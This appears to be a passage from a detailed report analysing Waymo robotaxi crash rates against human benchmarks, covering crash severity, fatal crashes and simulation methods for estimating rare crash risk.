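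Waymo also requests police reports only for crashes that it listed as serious or fatal in its federal filing. Its count would therefore miss a crash that it reported as moderate but the police rated serious, while the human benchmark includes every crash that the police rated serious. If three such crashes were missing, the reduction would be 90%.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, human drivers would have had about 169 and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

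*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found the same pattern over 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. At that mileage, the paper did not list front-to-rear injury crashes among the significant reductions, but the reduction is significant in Waymo's latest data.

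### Would a reasonable person have called the police?

Teoh and colleagues handled minor crashes differently. They began with 1,692 federal records covering all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736 with a usable description. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree.

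Of the 159 crashes judged reportable or possibly reportable, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The results by city are much less certain. The expected counts and intervals here come from applying the Poisson method to the study's figures.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
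| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 3% more | 87% fewer to 274% more |

The Austin crash rate, which IIHS's press release puts at 4% higher than that of human drivers, is based on two crashes. With one fewer, it would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

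The mix of cities hardly affects the overall figure. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a similar reduction, 67%.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable matters more. They were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes and classed the other 39 as "maybe". They cautiously counted both groups; the 25 alone would have given a larger reduction, of 88%.

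They also argue that their method is conservative because the federal data showed police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 42% of those they called possibly reportable. But the data also showed police involvement in 16% of the 577 crashes they had ruled out, or about 92, which weakens the argument. Across all three groups, about 180 crashes had police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable or possibly reportable.

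Some of these may have been trivial bumps that police attended only because a robotaxi was involved. But if 16% of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers excluded belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would be 44% below the human rate, which is still a clear advantage but a much smaller one.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The IIHS figure of 68% covers all police-reportable crashes, most of which hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two studies reached those percentages from very different rates, however:

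| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's figures | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| IIHS study | 0.28 | 1.51 |

Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out crashes they thought nobody would have reported, such as one where a person complained of pain but left the scene. Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that human drivers never report, which Teoh and colleagues did not do. Waymo's figures are therefore higher for both its own cars and human drivers, and the differences nearly cancel out when the two are compared.

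The human benchmarks can be compared city by city after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two methods agree closely, although they cover different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and many quieter places where Waymo's cars never went, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself during the study. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the densest streets, where its cars do much of their driving. These differences probably explain why the IIHS study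 found an advantage of only 35% in San Francisco.

Waymo's adjustment is sensible, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on a model. A more severe test compares Waymo's full count of alleged injuries with the lower IIHS rates for human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo, but Waymo's injury-crash rate in the four cities is still about 54% lower than the human rate.

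### Insurance claims

Insurance records don't depend on what people tell the police. In a liability claim, someone demands payment for harm they say the insured party caused. Claims also partly reflect who was responsible, since a driver hit from behind will usually make a claim rather than face one.

The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers from the same postal areas. In the first study, Waymo (2023) reported no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles. They found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the human drivers.

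Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* bases those percentages on nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. With only two bodily-injury claims, the reduction in that category could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%, even though the human baseline draws on more than 500,000 claims.

Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo (2024), these cars had features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The reductions were 86% and 90%, almost as large as before.

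Newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage, which addresses Koopman and Widen's worry that robotaxis might look safe only because they are new cars with good equipment. The two sets of percentages imply that people in newer cars have only roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general.

Claims are an imperfect measure too, because some people file them long after a crash, which can make the claim rate for recent miles look too low. People may also file claims against a large company that they wouldn't bother to file against a private driver, which would make Waymo look worse. Swiss Re carried out this study with Waymo, so it isn't an independent check.

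### Companies that publish no mileage

US companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies, including those that rely partly on human supervision, do not, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues found ten reportable or possibly reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Their crash rate can't be estimated without knowing how many miles they drove. It would be 4 per million miles, about the same as for human drivers, if they had driven 2.5 million miles, but only 1 per million if they had driven 10 million.

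Even with the mileage, those ten crashes would reveal little about Zoox's driverless service, because Zoox's cars apparently had a person on board. Every crash that counted as driverless in the IIHS data involved a Waymo or a Cruise car.

The study ends before June 2025, when Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee in each car. Calculating a driverless crash rate would require Tesla to publish miles and crashes separately for cars with and without an employee on board. A total for its customers' cars would not help, because people supervise those cars.

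The federal reporting order covers only US roads, so it provides no data on Baidu and other companies that run driverless taxis in China. Comparing those taxis with human drivers would require Chinese crash reports, mileage and a benchmark for Chinese drivers. Waymo's results can't substitute for this data because both the software and the traffic are different.

Where a regulator requires companies to report mileage, researchers can compare their crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses figures reported to California's regulators to compare Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. They had driven less than a million miles, but that was enough to show that one company's good record does not mean another company's cars are as safe.

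Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to assess every company's driverless cars from their rear-end collisions, without using mileage. If cars are struck from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, the number of times a fleet is struck can substitute for its missing mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the figure is 100, because nearly all their rear-end collisions are with other human drivers.

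Excluding Waymo gave a similar figure of 14, with an interval of 0 to 45. But nearly all the remaining driverless crashes involved Cruise, which no longer operates, so they provide almost no evidence about Tesla or Zoox today.

The method also can't establish an overall crash rate. A fleet that had ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same ratio. And if a fleet's sudden braking caused more people to run into it, its ratio would improve. The IIHS study is somewhat reassuring about Waymo here, because other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars. The interval is wide, from 65% less often to 3% more often, because there were only 13 such crashes, but it rules out the doubling that Koopman and Widen feared.

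### Waymo's role in the research

Waymo benefits from a good result, and its own employees developed the benchmark and analysed the crashes. The company says that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download its crash list, mileage and benchmark data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculations, but they still have to trust the data.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study independent. The researchers judged each crash themselves and built their own benchmark, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that companies had written and partly redacted. Two of them had also worked with Waymo employees on a checklist of good practice for such studies.

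The wording of the crash descriptions can affect the results. Jang used a language model to sort crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of these that way, apparently because of the companies' wording. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS team had no video to check the descriptions against.

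Companies have also left out important facts. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2024 consent order between NHTSA and Cruise, which had failed to report fully on the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Still, small omissions could not account for Waymo's 68% advantage. It would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, or had hidden about two-thirds of its reportable crashes.

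### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Critics argue that a machine should have to be safer than a careful driver. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for estimating how its service changes the current number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers.

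A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody records how many miles people drive while sober. If these drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate, now 18% of the average, would be 36% of theirs, and its advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%. The advantage would disappear only if their rate were 18% of the average or lower.

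Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data cover these drivers' crashes and mileage well enough. Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars with Uber drivers, but only in San Francisco and over a short distance.

### Slower streets and empty cars

Both studies exclude freeways from the human data, so Waymo's avoidance of freeways gives it no advantage in the comparison. Its cars may still have driven on easier roads than the human drivers did. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Part of that gap may be due to missing data, since police records lacked a speed limit for 24% of the human drivers' crashes.

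Waymo's adjustment for location should account for much of this difference, because it compares driving in the same small areas. But one area can contain both a fast main road and a quiet side street, and Waymo might use them in different proportions from other drivers. The available mileage isn't broken down by speed limit or time of day, so researchers can't correct for either. Night driving may raise Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers', because late-night driving is generally more dangerous and about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

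Waymo has a clearer advantage in injury counts because its cars often drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo had nobody in it. Only 6 of those 31 crashes had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which it carried passengers. If the crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, the number of injury crashes would rise from 21 to about 29, and the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. Jang found that the lack of passengers explains about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often their crashes cause injuries.

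Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys show the same 82% reduction. This is a good reply because it suggests that most of the benefit comes from having fewer crashes forceful enough to set off an airbag.

Robotaxis also drive extra miles without passengers. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, a 10-mile trip requires 20 miles of driving, and the reduction in injury crashes per trip falls from 82% to 64% compared with a person driving the 10 miles directly. Total injury crashes would increase only if more than about five and a half Waymo miles replaced each mile of human driving.

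### Remote staff and particular faults

Waymo's crash rate reflects the work of its remote assistants as well as its software. The company regards the assistants as part of the service, and says an outside audit found that its remote assistance programme follows industry practice. The combined rate is the right one for someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo. It is less useful for predicting the safety of a larger service with fewer assistants per car, because the rate could rise if the assistants now prevent many crashes.

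A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault, as with the school buses. Even a fault that injured people might barely change the average. At 200 million miles a year, human drivers would have about 42 serious-injury crashes and Waymo about two. If one fault caused an extra serious-injury crash every year, Waymo's reduction would fall from 95% to about 92%.

Breaking the results down by crash type partly shows whether a good average hides a danger to particular groups. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, so its average does not hide a worse record with pedestrians overall. But that category combines children with adults, so it could still hide a serious danger to children near school buses. Waymo says that its crash rates do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and it makes that judgment in its safety case.

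## How severe the crashes are

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the harm they do also depends on how severe each crash is, since an injury crash can cause anything from a sore neck to a death.

### How police and doctors grade injuries

US police officers usually grade everyone in a crash on a five-letter scale called KABCO:

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
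| K | Killed | |
| A | Suspected serious injury | A broken leg |
| B | Suspected minor injury | Visible cuts or bruises |
| C | Possible injury | Pain with nothing to see |
| O | No apparent injury | |

Medical researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury mainly by its threat to life: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 maximal, which is usually fatal. They often classify a person as seriously injured if their worst injury scores 3 or more.

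The police scale and the AIS can disagree because an officer at the roadside has no medical scans. A broken arm is an A on the police scale but often only a 2 on the AIS. Internal bleeding may look like a C to the officer and turn out to be an AIS 4.

Waymo counts a crash as serious if police graded anyone's injuries A (suspected serious injury) or K (killed), whether that person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. The injury can happen at any point in the crash, even if another car caused it. The count includes deaths so that a fleet with few serious injuries but many deaths would not look safe.

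Early crash reports may not match final counts. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reviewed 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026. Just over 80% caused no apparent injury, 15% caused possible injuries, and fewer than 1%, or one crash, caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo's own count for Los Angeles includes no serious crashes through June. The crash may have happened after June, or the police may have graded the injury as less serious.

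### Estimating severity when nobody is hurt

A crash that hurt nobody may have been harmless or may have been a lucky escape. To tell the difference, researchers estimate delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed caused by the collision. If a moving vehicle hits a stationary one and the two move off together, the stationary vehicle's delta-V is

ΔV = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where v is the speed of the moving vehicle, m₂ is its mass and m₁ is the mass of the vehicle it hits. A car that hits an identical parked car at 10 mph gives it a delta-V of 5 mph. On 16 November 2026 a truck hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix at more than 80 mph, by Waymo's figure, in a crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. At 80 mph, the Waymo's delta-V would have been about 40 mph if the two vehicles weighed the same, and 53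 mph if the truck weighed twice as much.

An injury-risk curve turns delta-V into a probability. Its usual form is

probability of injury = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ΔV))

Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to past crashes with known injuries. They fit separate values for each injury level and type of impact. A side impact, for example, is more dangerous than a frontal one at the same delta-V because a car door protects people less well than a bonnet.

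Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian Fatality Risk as a Function of Car Impact Speed*, fitted a curve for adults hit by the front of a car. A pedestrian is so much lighter than a car that their delta-V is close to the car's speed, v, in km/h:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v))

At 10 km/h the exponent is 6 and the probability is about 0.25%. At 60 km/h the exponent is 1.5 and the probability is about 18%, more than 70 times as high.

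Suppose two fleets each hit ten adults and nobody died. If the first fleet's impacts were all at 10 km/h, the curve gives 0.025 expected deaths, so it is unsurprising that nobody died. If the second fleet's impacts were all at 60 km/h, the curve gives 1.8 expected deaths and only about a 13% chance that all ten people would survive, so that fleet was lucky.

The curve can also be used to estimate how much braking reduces the risk of death. Waymo says its car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it struck the child in Santa Monica. For an adult, that would cut the risk of death from about 1.2% to 0.24%. The figures for a child may differ, and the curve is less reliable at low speeds, where deaths are rare.

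In Waymo's data through June 2026, 41% of the reported crashes had a delta-V (change in velocity during the crash) below 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. The share was 45% in an earlier edition covering about 127 million miles. The 2025 change in federal rules may have removed some of the lightest contacts from the reports, so crashes didn't necessarily get worse. Waymo calculates delta-V from its own sensor data and uses the larger of the two vehicles' values. The figure leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who can be badly hurt when the car barely changes speed. Waymo also says nobody can yet estimate a comparable share for human drivers with much certainty, so the 41% can't be used to tell whether Waymo's crashes are milder than those of human drivers.

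### Fatal crashes so far

Driverless Waymos had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). In October, the Los Angeles Times listed three fatal collisions and reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. A car ran into an empty Waymo at high speed while it was stopped at a red light, according to a news summary reposted on SegmentFault. The pile-up killed one person and a dog and injured five other people. It was the first fatal crash to involve an automated vehicle with no safety driver. (The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a test driver.)

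The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. An empty Waymo with its indicator on was slowing to turn right into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian on the pavement. A motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the road, according to a copy of the federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A car in the next lane then ran over him and drove off. Tempe police were searching for that driver, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

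The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. Police told CBS News that a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Police also said he had been crossing outside a crosswalk (Ardary, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, 2026).

None of these accounts describes the software failing to recognise something unusual. But some of the information comes from Waymo, which wrote the federal report on the Tempe crash. Legal blame also doesn't determine whether a different driver could have avoided the collision.

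The record also comes almost entirely from one company in one country. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, claims more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newsletter that Chinese censors take down posts about robotaxi crashes, so the absence of known deaths there is weak evidence of safety.

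### Fewer crashes but more harm

To combine crashes of different severity, multiply the rate at each level by the harm that a crash of that level does, and add the results:

expected harm per mile = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + … + rₙhₙ

r is the rate of crashes at each severity level, and h is the harm per crash. The numbers below are invented. Rates are per 100 million miles, and one unit of harm is the harm from a crash that only damages vehicles.

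| Severity | Harm per crash | Human crashes | Fleet crashes | Human harm | Fleet harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage only | 1 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Minor injury | 10 | 100 | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Serious injury | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Death | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 421 | 154 | 4,300 | 5,500 |

The fleet has 63% fewer crashes than the human drivers but does 28% more harm, because its three extra deaths add more harm than the avoided crashes would have caused. If a death counted for less than 600 units instead of 1,000, the fleet would do less harm than the human drivers.

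Federal crash reports make the total harm harder to calculate because they give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. The San Francisco pile-up, which killed one person and injured five, would count the same as a crash that killed one person and injured no one else.

### Can injury crashes predict deaths?

Deaths accumulate too slowly to measure precisely, so one might estimate them from injury crashes. In 2024, US police recorded about 46 injury crashes for every fatal one. An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and including them raises the ratio to about 68 to one. Waymo has had 183 injury crashes, so if they were fatal as often as human drivers' are, we would expect about 2.7 fatal ones (183/68).

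There are decent reasons to try this. A person's body tolerates the same forces whoever is driving, so if robotaxis' crashes had the same mix of speeds and impact types as human drivers' crashes, the same fraction should be fatal. An estimate based on 183 crashes is also much less affected by chance than one based on two or three. Waymo's advantage has not shrunk as severity rises. It was 68% for police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, and is 82% for injury crashes and 95% for serious ones in Waymo's figures.

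The ratio of injury crashes to fatal crashes among human drivers changes over time. Gavin's *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives 2,177,000 injury crashes and 34,439 fatal ones for 2016, a ratio of 63 to 1. By 2024 the ratio had fallen by about a quarter, to 46 to 1, even though people still did nearly all the driving.

The number of injury crashes per death also depends on the roads, because city streets produce many low-speed injuries, whereas the national figures include fast rural roads. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers on the same streets would have had about 1,024 injury crashes. If the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles holds on those streets, they would also have caused about three deaths, or one per 340 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be expected to cause 0.5 deaths instead of 2.7. Two of the three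 actual deaths fall within the places and dates that Waymo's data cover, which is too few to choose between these predictions, since there would be about a 10% chance of two or more even if 0.5 were right.

Serious injuries allow a better test. Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes among their 1,024 injury crashes, or about 1 in 18. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but Waymo's figures imply only three. If ten were the expected number, the chance of three or fewer would be under 1%. The ratio seems to have exaggerated the danger, though Waymo's count may be incomplete, and with three more serious crashes the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

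Using the human ratio to estimate deaths from serious crashes appears to err in the opposite direction, predicting too few deaths. Waymo's city figures imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which is consistent with the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe. If those deaths occurred in these crashes, two of the three serious crashes were fatal, compared with very roughly 1 in 19 for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a new ratio, but they give some reason to doubt that the human ratio applies to Waymo.

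### Different mistakes

The ratio of deaths to minor crashes might well differ for self-driving cars, because software removes some human errors and introduces new ones. Speeding, impairment, distraction and unworn seat belts are among the main reasons crashes kill people. Waymo designs its cars not to speed, its software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and the company requires passengers to wear seat belts, so deaths should fall by more than minor crashes do.

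Waymo has less control over crashes that other drivers start. By its own figures, it had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 241. For head-on crashes the figures were 9 and 13, and for secondary crashes, which begin with a collision between others, they were 19 and 30. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant. Crashes that others start therefore make up a larger share of Waymo's total than of human drivers', and their severity depends largely on how fast another driver was going.

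Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag deployed:

| What happened | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

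The reviewers concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

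That fall could easily have killed them, and the low injury grade reflects luck as much as the severity of the mistake. The company's comparison with human drivers also excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, so it leaves out some of the harm a car can cause by stopping in the wrong place.

A fault can also affect many cars at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across Wuhan, at least 100 of them according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Some stopped on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

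A fleet's earlier minor crashes would give no warning of such a failure, so extrapolating from them can at best estimate deaths from the kinds of crash the fleet already has.

### Deaths per mile

Two deaths in 271.3 million driverless miles give a direct estimate of Waymo's fatality rate: 0.74 per 100 million miles, a third below the US rate of 1.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be less than a tenth of the national rate or more than twice as high. Proving a 20% improvement over the national rate would take billions more miles.

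As with crash counts, the units differ. Waymo's figure includes every death in a crash that involved one of its cars, while the national figure counts each death once. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average, the comparable human figure would be about 1.65. Waymo compares better against that adjusted figure, but neither it nor the original national figure is a proper benchmark for city streets.

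If we count only deaths that a Waymo appears to have caused, the rate is zero, with an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles. The comparable rate for human drivers is probably no more than about 1.10, since most fatal crashes have at most one driver mainly to blame. So even on this more favourable count, the evidence only just supports the claim that Waymo is no worse than human drivers.

These calculations exclude the Dallas death because Waymo's mileage data don't cover that city or month. If Waymo drove another 50 million miles from July to September, including that death would give three deaths in about 320 million miles, or roughly 0.9 per 100 million, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.7. It is not publicly known whether the person with life-threatening injuries in Phoenix survived, and another death would raise the estimate further.

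The evidence that Waymo reduces total harm is stronger than the evidence that it reduces deaths. With the invented weights above, and leaving out damage-only crashes, Waymo's record through June implies nearly 80% less harm per mile than human driving. If its true death rate were 2.7, the top of the interval, the reduction would still be about half. At that rate, Waymo would do more harm than human drivers only if a death counted for more than about 310 minor injuries, instead of the 100 assumed here.

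## Estimating crash risk from simulation and near misses

Waymo's fleet would need billions more miles to prove a modest reduction in deaths. A simulator can cover long distances without hurting anyone, and it can test new software before it is used on public roads. Near misses also provide data sooner, because they happen far more often than crashes. Both approaches replace missing crash data with assumptions about how other people drive or how near misses turn into crashes.

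### Why plain simulation is slow

The simplest method is Monte Carlo sampling. A program sets up traffic scenarios at random, each as often as it would occur on real roads, runs the driving software in them and counts the crashes. If a scenario ends in a crash with probability p, the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε is roughly

N = 1 / (p × ε²)

For a crash probability of one in a million and an error of 10%, N is 100 million. That many runs would produce about 100 crashes, give or take 10. If each run covered ten seconds, the test would simulate 32 years of driving. Many computers can share the work, but a car that is ten times safer needs ten times as many runs.

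### Importance sampling

Almost all of those 100 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling uses dangerous scenarios more often and then corrects for having done so:

1. Build a model of normal traffic that gives each scenario x its true probability, P(x).
2. Choose a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are more common.
3. Draw n scenarios from q and run the driving software in each.
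4. Weight each crash by w = P(x)/q(x), and average over all the runs.

The estimate is

crash probability ≈ (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

where c is 1 if a run ended in a crash and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios, and the software crashes in 1% of those and never otherwise. The true crash probability is then one in a million. A tester who makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 20,000 runs would expect these results:

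| | Hard braking | Ordinary driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Sampling probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.02 | 0 |

Dividing 0.02 by 20,000 gives the right answer, one in a million. The 100 crashes again give an error of about 10%, but with 5,000 times fewer runs.

The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every scenario in which the software might crash. Its precision depends on how well the tester guessed which scenarios cause crashes. Suppose the software also crashes in one in a million ordinary scenarios, which doubles the true probability. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 1% chance of including such a crash, so most tests would still give one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. A test that included one would count it as two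 crashes and give about one in 10,000, which is 50 times the true probability.

### Finding the dangerous scenarios

Real traffic has too many variables for anyone to pick the dangerous scenarios by hand. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, had a program search for them. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with six cars, five of which imitated recorded human drivers. They measured danger by time to collision, how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The program ran a batch of scenarios, shifted the sampling distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeated this many times. The resulting traffic tended to box in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

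This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For one of the rarest events in the study, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, the estimates were:

| Method | Runs | Events per million runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 1.3 million | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

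The comparison appears to leave out the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. The search was much shorter (20,000 runs) for a second driving model that used camera images. A long search is worthwhile mainly for rarer events, or when testers can reuse the result.

Crashes by earlier, weaker versions of the software can also help find failures in the current one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict failures from crashes that happened earlier in training. In a racing simulator, the method typically found a crash within 5 runs, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. This shows that it finds failures faster, but measuring how often they happen is harder. The method also assumes that new software fails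 in much the same situations as old software. That may not have held for Waymo's August 2025 update, after which its cars began driving past stopped school buses.

Another approach, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. The program starts with random scenarios, keeps the most dangerous tenth, creates variations on those, and again keeps the most dangerous tenth. Six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million, though each stage requires measuring only a probability of one in ten. A car a thousand times safer would need only three more stages. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues refined this approach in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) by making the stages smoother and calculating which small changes make a scenario more dangerous.

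*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used multilevel splitting to test openpilot, a commercial driver assistance system made by Comma AI. Failure was defined as a time to collision below 0.1 seconds. The system failed in about 1 of every 10,000 simulated ten-second highway runs, or once every 1,250 miles, mostly because direct sunlight or heavy rain interfered with its vision software.

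That rate is hard to reconcile with the system's record. Customers had driven more than 10 million miles with openpilot, which at one failure per 1,250 miles would mean about 8,000 collisions or extremely close calls, yet there was little public discussion of incidents. The people supervising the system may have prevented most of them. The simulation had no supervisor and lacked the radar that most cars with openpilot use. Its highway scenes may also have been harder than normal driving.

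### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gave the underlying problem its name. The events that matter are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. This makes it hard to train software for those events as well as to test it. Liu and Feng show that if only one example in a million is informative, the other examples can add so much noise that the variance of the training signal is at least a million times larger than it would be without them. (The result rests on a simplifying assumption about how the noise is spread.)

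The risk of rare crashes is even harder to estimate in complex scenes. In importance sampling, the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every time step. If each of 100 steps has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can be anywhere from about 0.00003 to 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the average. Liu and Feng cite this as the reason most earlier studies tested only simple scenes, such as one car changing lanes.

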